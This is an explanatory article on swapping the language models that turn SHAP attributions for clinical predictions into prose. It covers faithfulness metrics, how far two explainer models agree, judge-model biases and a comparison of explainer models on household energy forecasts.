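# Swapping language models in tools that explain clinical predictions: reliability, customisation and drift

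## How a language model comes to explain another model's prediction

Clinical prediction tools use measurements already in a patient's record to estimate how likely an event is, such as an irregular heartbeat, badly controlled pain after surgery, or death within a year. The statistical model that produces the estimate is called the *predictive model*, and it often combines dozens of measurements in ways that nobody can follow by reading its formula. Explainable AI is the field that tries to recover the reasons for such predictions. Its most common methods for tabular data give each input an *attribution*, a signed number for how much that input raised or lowered the prediction. In recent years, developers have added a stage in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) turns the attributions into a few sentences of prose. This language model is called the *explainer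 model*, and its text is called the *narrative*.

The explainer model runs last and makes no predictions, so designers tend to treat it as replaceable. A hospital might use ChatGPT today and switch to a model on its own machine next year. Whether a patient's explanation stays the same after the switch depends on what information the explainer model receives and how much it has to add on its own.

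Developers added the extra stage because readers struggled with the numbers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for spotting money mules, people whose bank accounts carry criminal money. It reports that analysts were first shown the attributions as bar charts, which they found slow to read, and that written summaries helped them form a first hypothesis sooner. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, reports scores of 0.270 for raw attributions and 0.793 for narratives on how well each helps a reader make sense of a case, although the narratives covered only 94% of the total attribution.

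### From patient data to narrative

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, describe every stage of one such chain, a monitor for irregular heartbeats. A wearable device records the heart's electrical signal and reduces each beat to 40 features, such as the duration of the QRS complex, the spike that appears when the heart's main chambers activate. On a server, a model made of many small decision trees labels the beat and gives a confidence score. A second program computes an attribution for each feature and keeps the three to five largest.

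Software then follows fixed rules to assemble the *prompt*, the text sent to the explainer model. The prompt contains the label, the confidence, a baseline value and, for each selected feature, its name, measured value, attribution and sign. It also sets the order of the report (decision, ranked drivers, short interpretation, cautions) and forbids diagnoses that the evidence does not support. The explainer model determines the wording of the narrative it returns, which the clinician then reads.

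### Where the attributions come from

Most of these systems use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the payoff is the prediction and the players are the features. Let $F$ be the set of all features, $S$ a subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $f_x(S)$ the model's average prediction when only the patient's values for the features in $S$ are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is

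$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the average prediction when the value of feature $i$ becomes known in addition to those in $S$. This change depends on which values were already known, because features interact and overlap, so the formula averages over every order in which the values could become known. Four features have 24 possible orders. For any one feature, there are eight subsets of the other three. The empty subset and the full one each have a weight of 1/4, and the other six each have a weight of 1/12.

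SHAP's most useful property for an explainer is *additivity*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

The baseline $\phi_0$ is the average prediction when nothing about the patient is known. Adding all the attributions to it gives exactly the model's prediction for that patient. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive attributions has this property together with two others: missing features get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature matters more, that feature's attribution does not fall. Attributions can add up to the prediction without having the last property. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an older method for decision trees, which can lower a feature's attribution when its effect has grown.

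Computing $f_x(S)$ also requires a choice of how to average over the unknown features, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof of uniqueness holds only once that choice is fixed. Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for dependence between features, while common shortcuts treat the features as independent. If creatinine tends to rise with age, the two approaches can give different attributions for the same patient, and the difference will carry over into the narrative whichever language model writes it.

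Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the other well-known method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the predictive model on each, and fits a simple model to the predictions, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The simple model's weights serve as attributions, though with LIME's usual settings they need not add up to the prediction.

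Some tools use the SHAP label loosely. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, estimate "SHAP-inspired" contributions by shuffling one feature at a time and recording the change in predicted risk. This method doesn't average over the orders in which features can be added, so the contributions are not guaranteed to sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A narrative that presents them as shares of the risk would be wrong even if it copied each number correctly.

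### One patient, from numbers to words

Take an invented patient on a hospital ward, and a predictive model that estimates the probability of serious deterioration within 48 hours. The baseline risk is 0.20. Raised creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function, adds 0.09, age adds 0.07 and low blood pressure adds 0.03, while a normal oxygen saturation takes off 0.04. The sum gives the predicted risk:

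$$0.20+0.09+0.07+0.03-0.04=0.35$$

In real tools, the attributions often do not add up directly to the displayed risk. Khalid and colleagues compute attributions in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. On that scale the step from 0.20 to 0.35 is about 0.77 instead of 0.15, and a narrative that turned an attribution of 0.46 into "46 percentage points" would be badly wrong. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a liver-disease tool whose attributions are computed before calibration, a last correction of the model's probabilities, so their sum need not match the risk on the screen.

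The prompt for the invented patient can follow the layout of Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, who study credit, education and employment. After a statement of the goal, their prompt has five parts: the context of the data, a note on what SHAP values mean, the person's profile with comparison values, the top attributions, and the writing task. A short version, with profile and attributions merged, might look like this:

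```
GOAL: Explain to the ward doctor why the model gave this patient
this risk.

CONTEXT: The model estimates the probability of serious
deterioration within 48 hours.

ATTRIBUTIONS: A positive number raised the predicted risk, a
negative number lowered it. Baseline plus attributions equals
the predicted risk.

PATIENT:
feature                  value      average    attribution
creatinine               2.1 mg/dL  1.0 mg/dL  +0.09
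age                      78 years   62 years   +0.07
systolic blood pressure  94 mmHg    128 mmHg   +0.03
oxygen saturation        97%        94%        -0.04

BASELINE RISK: 0.20    PREDICTED RISK: 0.35

TASK: Write at most five sentences. Start with the largest
attribution, ignoring signs. Use only the information above.
Do not add diagnoses or advice.
```

A correct narrative would be:

> The model estimates this patient's risk of serious deterioration within 48 hours at 35%, against a baseline of 20%. The raised creatinine (2.1 mg/dL) adds the most, 9 percentage points, and the patient's age (78) adds another 7. The normal oxygen saturation (97%) lowers the estimate by 4 points, and the low blood pressure (94 mmHg) raises it by 3.

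Anyone can check this text against the prompt. The directions, order and sizes all match, and the text adds nothing that isn't in the prompt. This agreement is called *faithfulness*. A sentence naming low blood pressure as the main reason would sound reasonable to most doctors but would be false, because that feature has the smallest attribution of the four.

Designers also decide how many attributions to pass to the explainer model. Van den Bulck and colleagues pass on the three largest. In this example, that rule would leave out blood pressure, and a reader who added up the rest would get 0.32. Tokatlı passes on five, which in HepDecide account for 58% to 73% of the total attribution.

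The narrative above is rather dry. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) would class it as close to a description, which lists contributions, whereas a full narrative connects them into an account of why the model made its prediction. Attributions contain no such connections, so the explainer model has to draw them from what it learned in training. One of Khalid and colleagues' examples shows this. The predictive model labelled a beat an anomaly with 92% confidence, mainly because of a wide QRS complex and an inverted T-wave. The narrative correctly called these strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction, a particular kind of extra beat, but the attributions alone do not supply that diagnosis. Such connections make a narrative pleasant to read, but they are also the part the prompt controls least, and so the part where a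 different explainer model can differ most.

### Explaining with attributions, without them, and explaining oneself

A language model can also write an explanation without seeing any attributions. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "SHAPstories", which are written from the case, the prediction and the SHAP values, from "LLMstories", which are written from only the case, the prediction and a description of the features. Given only the ward patient's measurements and the figure 0.35, a language model could guess that creatinine and blood pressure matter, because they matter in medicine generally. It could not work out that this predictive model gave age more than twice the weight of blood pressure. The result is a guess about the patient presented as an explanation of the model, and the prompt contains nothing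 to check it against.

A language model can also explain its own prediction. If a doctor asks a chatbot for a risk estimate and then for its reasons, the same model produces both, so replacing it changes the estimate as well as the reasons. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) has separate sections on explaining language models and on using them to explain other systems. A model's stated reasons may also differ from a SHAP analysis. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of teaching quality, measures their agreement across 1,230 transcripts by comparing the ten sentences that SHAP ranks highest with the ten that a language model ranks highest.

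In the arrangement with attributions, the language model that explains the prediction can be replaced without changing the predicted risk or the attributions, so only the prose of the explanation can change.

### Hosted models, open-weight models, snapshots and temperature

A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and the clinic's software sends it prompts and receives text over the internet. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machine. An open-weight model can also be hosted. For example, Martens and colleagues used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 through an online service.

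Providers revise their hosted models, and many let developers request a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version. One of the five explainer models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study is mistral-large-2512, where 2512 means December 2025. A model name without a date may later refer to a newer version. Downloaded model parameters stay the same until somebody replaces the file.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word or word fragment from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely candidate, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Van den Bulck and colleagues set all five models to zero to reduce variation between repeated calls. However, *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 language models reached through a single access service, reports that 47 of them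 did not apply a requested temperature of zero. A developer who swaps models but keeps the same settings file may therefore get more randomness than before.

### The plug-and-play explainer

*eHealth Assistant AI Chatbot Using a Large Language Model* (Pap and Oniga, 2024) states the swapping idea most clearly, though it describes a related kind of tool. Its chat assistant answers patients' questions from their own blood pressure readings, prescriptions and medicine leaflets. It looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and uses no predictive model or attributions. Pap and Oniga wanted to keep medical data on their own hardware and avoid paying for ChatGPT, so they connected the assistant to Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models locally behind a common interface. Their "plug-and-play" approach lets an administrator change the language model without touching the patient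 data, the messaging server or any other setting. Of the models they tried, three small ones worked best, namely Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 3.8B and Mistral 7B.

Pap and Oniga present swapping language models as a safeguard, since an administrator who finds one model unfair can install a fairer one. But they did not test the language models' performance, and they concede that switching "could lead to biased results". In one of their sample conversations, the assistant omitted a second condition for which the patient had no treatment. Their tests were not designed to show whether another of the three models would have mentioned it.

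Developers of tools that work from attributions also describe the language model as replaceable. Martens and colleagues call their prompts "agnostic" to both the predictive model and the language model, and they wrote connecting code that lets a developer insert any language model. Wang and colleagues describe each stage of their pain tool as an "independent and replaceable module". They checked the narratives by hand against the numbers, which is more than most teams do, but that check doesn't show how a replacement for the language model they used would write. Tokatlı's liver tool is also modular, but Tokatlı claims no quantitative evaluation of its text layer because the records were not kept.

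### Three meanings of "interchangeable"

In all these designs, the language model is swappable in one sense, because the software still runs with a new model, which accepts the prompt and returns readable text. This is convenient and needs only a common interface.

A stronger meaning is that *the average quality stays the same*, which working software does not guarantee. Martens and colleagues' code worked with GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, but they found the narratives from Gemini and Llama less convincing. They call this anecdotal, and all three models are now old, so the ranking matters little. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still lists the relative performance of different language models among the open questions for critical care.

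The most demanding meaning is that the same patient gets the same explanation. Evidence from industrial sensors shows that models can fall far short of this even when they nearly always follow the rules in their prompt. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), locally run models explained 260 incidents, and 1,296 of the 1,300 explanations followed the rules. The two smaller models quoted a measurement in 14 to 15% of their explanations, Mistral 7B in 45% and Qwen 2.5 32B in 65%. Replacing one of the smaller models with Qwen would therefore change whether a measurement is quoted in at least about half of the explanations.

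Explainer models with the same average score can still differ in this way. Suppose two models each get a direction wrong for five patients in a hundred. Their scores are identical, but if the errors fall on different patients, their explanations contradict each other for ten patients in a hundred. A doctor who reads the ward patient's narrative before and after a replacement could see new reasons for an unchanged risk of 0.35, and might well conclude that the patient's condition had changed.

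Two good narratives may give the same explanation in quite different words. *NEURON* counts a narrative as stable when it mentions the same clinical factors from run to run. That standard would be too lenient for the ward patient, because a narrative could name all four features and still present low blood pressure as the main problem, drawing attention away from the kidneys. The features' directions and order also have to match, as does anything the explainer model adds of its own. Testing this requires comparing both models' narratives for the same patients, pair by pair.

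## How to measure whether two explanations say the same thing

A doctor can compare two narratives about one patient by reading both. A hospital that wants to replace its explainer model would have to compare narratives for hundreds of patients, so researchers have looked for ways to turn narratives back into data that a program can check.

### Turning a narrative back into data

The usual method adds a second language model, the *extractor*. Its prompt contains the narrative and a list of the predictive model's features with a short description of each. The prompt omits the attributions so that the extractor can't read the right answer into a vague sentence. For each feature in the narrative, the extractor records the value given, the direction (+1 for raising the prediction, −1 for lowering it) and the importance rank. From the sentence "The normal oxygen saturation (97%) lowers the estimate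 by 4 points", it should record the value 97 and the direction −1. An ordinary program then compares each entry with the true value, direction and rank. The extractor does not score the narrative, unlike a language model used as a judge (a *judge model*).

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, built this method for SHAP narratives and tested the reliability of the extractor, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 20 cases from each of three models, which predicted football awards, credit risk and exam results. To test whether the extractor missed errors, they shuffled the attributions among the features before the explainer model received them, which produced 60 faulty narratives. The extractor found errors in all 60. This was a fairly easy test, because a shuffle usually causes several errors at once and the extractor had to find only one. To test for false alarms, they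 ran the extractor on 60 narratives that their own team had written. It flagged eight, but seven of those did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, so there was one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, ran five extractors on the same 100 narratives and got different accuracies, particularly for rank. Even a single extractor at temperature zero counted 31 faulty narratives on one pass and 30 on another. Some of the mistakes came from vague wording. For example, if a narrative calls one feature's effect "slight" and the next one's "minor", their order is unclear. They reduced such mistakes by letting the five extractors vote.

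Van den Bulck and colleagues used an extractor from a company that had supplied none of their explainer models, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. At this error rate, a comparison of two explainer models should use the same extractor for both. Otherwise, a difference between the extractors could be mistaken for a difference between the narratives.

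### Scoring a narrative against the attributions

Let $E$ be the set of features for which the extractor returned an entry, $x_j$ the entry for feature $j$, and $x_j^*$ the true one. The accuracy is the share of entries that are right:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j\in E}\mathbf{1}[x_j=x_j^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula gives *value accuracy* when the entries are values, *sign accuracy* when they are directions, and *rank accuracy* when they are ranks. Rank accuracy penalises small errors heavily, because swapping two neighbours puts both in the wrong place. A narrative that named the ward patient's age first, then the creatinine, then the oxygen saturation would score only 1/3.

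Some narratives mention a feature without a direction, as in "oxygen saturation also played a part". The formula skips any entry that the extractor leaves empty. But Ichmoukhamedov et al. and Van den Bulck et al. allow empty entries only for values, so the extractor has to guess +1 or −1 for a missing direction. He and Martens use a variant of the formula that counts a missing entry as correct, mainly so that a narrative can use "many" instead of a number. *NEURON* uses a stricter score that counts a missing direction as a failure.

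Sign accuracy can depend heavily on how missing directions are scored. Suppose a narrative gives the right direction for creatinine, the wrong one for age and none for oxygen saturation. Its sign accuracy is 1/2 if the missing direction is left out, 2/3 if it counts as correct and 1/3 if it counts as a failure. Leaving out missing directions also lets an explainer model score 100% by giving directions only for the obvious features.

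Two further scores therefore measure how much the narrative covers. Let $K$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions and $M$ the set of features that the narrative mentions:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{|M\cap K|}{k}\qquad\qquad\text{attribution coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j\in M\cap K}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in K}|\phi_j|}$$

The ward patient's three largest attributions are +0.09 for creatinine, +0.07 for age and −0.04 for oxygen saturation. Their absolute values add up to 0.20. A narrative that omits oxygen saturation has a completeness of 2/3 and covers 80% of the attribution. One that omits creatinine has the same completeness but covers only 55%. Neither score measures whether the narrative describes a feature correctly. *NEURON*'s stricter score counts a feature only if its name, value and direction are all correct. Its narratives averaged 0.72 on this score and 0.94 on attribution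 coverage.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used the accuracy scores to compare four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large 2407) with human writers. Each model had a sign accuracy of at least 0.96, about the same as the humans' 0.97. Rank accuracy varied more, and Llama-3 had the lowest, at about 0.82. A shorter prompt containing the same data lowered sign and rank accuracy for every model, and in the worst case sign accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.77. Because scores depend on the prompt as well as the model, a hospital can't assume that a published score will hold for its own setup.

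### Equal scores, different explanations

Suppose two explainer models each write a narrative about the ward patient's three largest attributions. Narrative B gets only the direction of oxygen saturation wrong, and narrative C gets only the direction of age wrong.

| Feature | Attribution | Narrative B | Narrative C | B and C agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | +0.09 | raises risk | raises risk | yes |
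| Age | +0.07 | raises risk | lowers risk | no |
| Oxygen saturation | −0.04 | raises risk | lowers risk | no |

Narratives B and C each have a sign accuracy of 2/3, and both mention all three features, so their completeness and attribution coverage are perfect. But they give the same sign for only one of the three features. A doctor who read B before the language model was replaced and C afterwards would find two of the three reasons reversed.

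The general rule is simple. Let $e$ be the share of directions that each model gets wrong, and $o$ the share that both get wrong. There are only two directions, so two models that are both wrong about a feature agree with each other:

$$\text{agreement}=1-2e+2o$$

For B and C, $e=1/3$ and $o=0$, so their agreement is 1/3. If both had made the same mistake, $o$ would also be 1/3 and they would agree completely. Two models can therefore be equally accurate without being interchangeable. Even if both have a sign accuracy of 0.98, they can differ on up to 4% of directions. With four features per narrative, that could affect up to 16 patients in 100.

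How close real models come to that limit depends on whether they make the same mistakes, and another experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues provides some evidence. They reversed every sign and the order of importance in the prompt. This produced absurd inputs, such as that scoring five goals hurt a team's chances of an award. Between 15% and 31% of the directions in the resulting narratives still matched the original table, apparently because the explainer models had replaced implausible directions with sensible ones. All four models did this, so their errors probably occur on the same surprising attributions. But Mistral Large did it only about half as often as GPT-4o, so the two cannot have made all the same changes.

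### Comparing two narratives with each other

Measures of direct agreement come from research on a related problem, comparing different attribution methods' explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations disagree. Most named a different set of top features, a different order or a different direction. Almost none cared about differences in the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into formulas that compare the top $k$ features of each explanation.

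The same idea works for extracted narratives. Let $M_a$ and $M_b$ be the sets of features that two narratives mention, and $s_a(j)$ and $s_b(j)$ the directions they give for feature $j$:

$$\text{feature overlap}=\frac{|M_a\cap M_b|}{|M_a\cup M_b|}$$

$$\text{direction agreement}=\frac{|\{j\in M_a\cap M_b:\ s_a(j)=s_b(j)\}|}{|M_a\cap M_b|}$$

Feature overlap measures whether the narratives mention the same features, but not whether they agree on the direction of each feature's effect. B and C have a feature overlap of 1 but a direction agreement of 1/3. Direction agreement covers only shared features, so it doesn't detect omissions. If two narratives mention three features each and share only creatinine, their direction agreement can be 1 even though most of their content differs.

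Krishna and colleagues avoid this by dividing by $k$ instead of by the number of shared features, which would give 1/3 here. But a low score could then mean either different features or opposite directions, so reporting overlap and direction separately is clearer. Neither measure accounts for the order of the features. Krishna and colleagues also count the features that have the same rank in both explanations, while *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) prefers a correlation between the two complete rankings.

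All of these measures need a shared list of feature names. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, studied language models that name the three factors behind their own decisions, such as which financial adviser suits a client. When the models could choose their own names for the factors, a measure of how much the answers changed between repeated queries was 0.929. It fell to 0.235 with a fixed list of names, so much of the apparent disagreement had come from naming. An extractor that must choose from the predictive model's own feature list avoids this problem.

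### What the measures leave out

Compare two possible sentences about the ward patient:

> The raised creatinine (2.1 mg/dL) adds the most to the estimated risk.

> The raised creatinine (2.1 mg/dL) adds the most to the estimated risk, almost certainly because the patient is dehydrated, and the team should give fluids without delay.

Both sentences give the same feature, value, direction and rank, so every measure described so far scores them as identical. The second sentence also adds a cause, a degree of certainty, a recommendation and an urgent tone, none of which the attributions support. A doctor would be far more likely to act on these additions than on the order of the features.

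Causal claims have proved hard to score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had the extractor record the reason that the narrative gave for each feature's effect, and they tried to detect bad reasons by their *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they altered 47 reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it did not rise consistently when explainer models invented reasons for reversed attributions, probably because the models made even false reasons sound natural. The accuracy scores don't help either, because they don't distinguish a list of contributions from an account of causes, as *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* points out.

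Value, sign and rank accuracy also do not measure the advice in a narrative. One of Van den Bulck and colleagues' sample narratives, about a refused loan, advises the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48. It scores perfectly on all three measures, and would have done so with different advice.

For tone, Van den Bulck and colleagues count positive and negative words from a standard list and divide the difference by the total. This is crude because the list includes ordinary terms of the subject. It counts "risk" as negative, which seems to be partly why their credit narratives scored more negative than the others. Narratives about a patient's risk of deterioration would have the same problem. The score is also a poor measure of certainty, since "may" and "certainly" can appear in equally positive sentences.

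### Why similar wording is a poor test

A much simpler method is to skip the extraction and have a program measure how similar the two texts are. Older scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words. Newer methods convert each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and calculate the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

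Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from anyone with chest tightness and an instruction to administer it. Frias also tested a working software check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, and it missed all 56 changes. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise finds that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic and does not capture negation.

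Frias's sentence collections are small, and embeddings do capture some meaning. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79 to 90% of the time. But explainer models generate their own wording, so evaluators can't keep this overlap equal in practice.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found the same weakness in SHAP narratives. They measured how similar each model's narratives were to human-written ones about the same cases, and the averages were between 0.92 and 0.93. When they reversed the signs and ranks in the prompt, the averages fell by at most about 0.01. Two narratives about one patient will nearly always score as similar, because they discuss the same creatinine, age and oxygen saturation.

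### Faithful to SHAP, but not necessarily to the predictive model

All the accuracy scores use the attributions as ground truth. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure faithfulness to the predictive model only if the SHAP values are faithful to it.

Attribution methods can disagree about which features mattered most to a prediction. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods, including SHAP and LIME, to a neural network that predicts whether COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm, rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. SHAP and LIME agreed closely on images, so the problem varies with the data. When two methods disagree, an explainer model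 could write two narratives, each faithful to one method's attributions, that give opposite reasons for the same prediction.

Checking the attributions requires going back to the predictive model. *NEURON* does this by altering inputs at random and comparing the change in the prediction with the change that the SHAP values imply. It also adds a little noise to a patient's data and checks whether the top features stay the same. The average overlap was 0.75, using the feature overlap formula above. Small variations in the measurements would therefore change some of the reasons given for a prediction, even if the explainer model copied every attribution correctly.

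Comparing two explainer models can't uncover such faults, because both receive the same attributions and will repeat the same errors. Getting the same explanation on every run doesn't rule them out either. In their study of advisers, Pawar and colleagues changed one factor at a time and recorded how often the decision changed. In 57.6% of the answers, a factor the language model had left out mattered more than the weakest of the three it had named. Those models were explaining their own decisions, but the same test works for a clinical predictive model. For example, a tester can set the creatinine to a normal value, run the model again and see whether the predicted risk falls.

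## How judges and readers rate explanations from different models

Sign accuracy and the other scores described so far compare a narrative with the attributions. In most published comparisons of explainer models, a person or a language model instead reads each narrative and rates it, which is quicker. A hospital looking for the best explainer model will therefore mostly find these ratings.

In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, the three largest SHAP attributions for predictions about house prices and school students. Each model wrote 90 narratives, which the researchers rated from 0 to 2. GPT-4 scored higher for correctness (1.79 against 1.21), completeness (1.70 against 1.42) and added context (0.89 against 0.52), and its narratives were about twice as long. GPT-3.5 made far more mistakes but scored marginally higher for fluency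 (0.81 against 0.78).

### How a judge model arrives at a score

Three people can rate 180 narratives but not many thousands, so later studies mostly use judge models. The judge's prompt contains the narrative, the data behind it and a rubric that defines each mark. Some judges score one narrative at a time, while others pick the better of two or rank a whole list.

G-Eval is a common method for scoring one narrative at a time. The judge model first turns a criterion such as accuracy into a short list of things to check, then works through the list and fills in a mark, often from 1 to 5. G-Eval then uses the probabilities that the judge assigned to the five marks as weights:

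$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\cdot P(i)$$

If a judge reads the ward patient's narrative and assigns a probability of 0.1 to a mark of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 5, the score is 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3. A second narrative, with 0.3 for a 3 and 0.7 for a 4, would score 3.7. Both would get a 4 if the judge gave only the most likely mark. The decimals reveal small differences, but they come from the judge's uncertainty about the mark and do not show that a reader would notice a difference. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.514 between G-Eval scores and human judgments, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

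### Length, order and family

Factors unrelated to quality also influence judge models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites studies in which reordering the candidate answers changed the judge's choice, and one in which judges tended to favour long sentences. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) names the sentiment of the text as another such factor.

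A judge may also favour text from its own model family. This is hard to prove because that family's text may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated this bias from differences in text quality in an experiment with four open-weight families and 9,312 judgments. Each judge chose between answers to general prompts, and no judge rated its own text.

Each judge favoured its own model family, scoring that family's answers higher than the other three judges did. The advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and was 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families can hide or exaggerate this bias. The Yi judge gave both groups about 50% of the available points, which looks fair, but the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 42%, so the Yi judge had raised weak answers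 to an average score. The Qwen judge looks strongly biased on the same comparison, with 62% for Qwen answers and about 46% for the others, but the other three judges also rated Qwen's answers relatively highly, at 54%.

Familiarity may explain much of this family effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment, and the effect shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability. They present this as a description, not as proof of a cause.

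The size of the bias varies too much to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a similar test gave advantages of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but the Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. The order of the answers can matter even more than family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55% of pairs. Scoring narratives one at a time avoids the effect of order, but not those of length and family.

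### Three explainer models and one household's electricity

The most systematic comparison of explainer models that work from attributions comes from energy forecasting. Lukassen and colleagues used four statistical models to forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. Three language models then explained the forecasts to a reader with no technical training. They were GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers.

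The researchers also varied whether the explainer models received SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions, and tested each model with up to eight styles of prompt, from a plain instruction to a procedure that merges seven drafts. This produced 660 explanations of at most 200 words each. Two judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored them with G-Eval on four criteria, and the researchers averaged their scores.

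To compare the influence of each choice, they calculated $\omega^2$ (omega squared), the share of the variation in scores that a choice accounts for. With $N$ explanations and $d+1$ options to choose from,

$$\omega^2=\frac{d\,(F-1)}{d\,(F-1)+N}$$

where $F$ compares the variation between options with the variation within them. For the choice of explainer model and relevance to experts, $F$ was 332 with three options and 660 explanations, which gives 0.50. For the choice of attributions, $F$ was only 6.3, which gives 0.02.

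| Criterion | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | $\omega^2$ explainer | $\omega^2$ prompt | $\omega^2$ attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.71 | 4.73 | 4.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to lay readers | 4.72 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to experts | 4.45 | 3.95 | 3.39 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Helpfulness | 4.78 | 4.28 | 3.99 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
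| Average | 4.66 | 4.29 | 3.90 | | | |

The choice of explainer model mattered more than any other choice on every criterion, which is a strong reason not to treat the model as a neutral component.

The prompt and the explainer model also interacted strongly, with an $\omega^2$ between 0.28 and 0.41. The best prompt depended on the model, so a developer who swaps the model may also need to change the prompt.

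Most of the apparent drop in quality that the study attributes to step-by-step reasoning comes from the absence of DeepSeek-R1, the highest scorer, which was not tested with the two prompt styles that asked for such reasoning. GPT-4o and Llama averaged about 4.10 on the other six styles. With step-by-step reasoning, they averaged 4.17 when the prompt contained no examples and 4.01 when it did.

The 660 explanations cover only 12 different forecasts, from four forecasting models over three weeks, all for one house. The study is good evidence that judges rate the three language models differently, but weak evidence about how large the difference would be for other data.

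### What the high scores reward

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, but it was also one of the two judges. The other judge, GPT-4, comes from the same family as GPT-4o, while neither judge was related to Llama. Averaging the two judges' scores halves the effect of either one's bias. If GPT-4 was neutral, the DeepSeek judge would have had to overrate its own explanations by about 0.74 points, relative to GPT-4o's, to produce the whole lead of 0.37. That would be a very large bias on a five-point scale, so part of the lead is probably real. But DeepSeek-R1 led only on relevance and helpfulness, where the rubrics are most subjective. It matched GPT-4o on accuracy, which a judge can check against the data.

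It is more worrying that explanations written without attributions scored almost as well as those written with them. For the three machine-learning forecasters, they averaged 4.24, against 4.28 with either SHAP or LIME. Attributions noticeably improved only relevance to experts, by about 0.2 points, and Llama showed no significant gain even on that measure.

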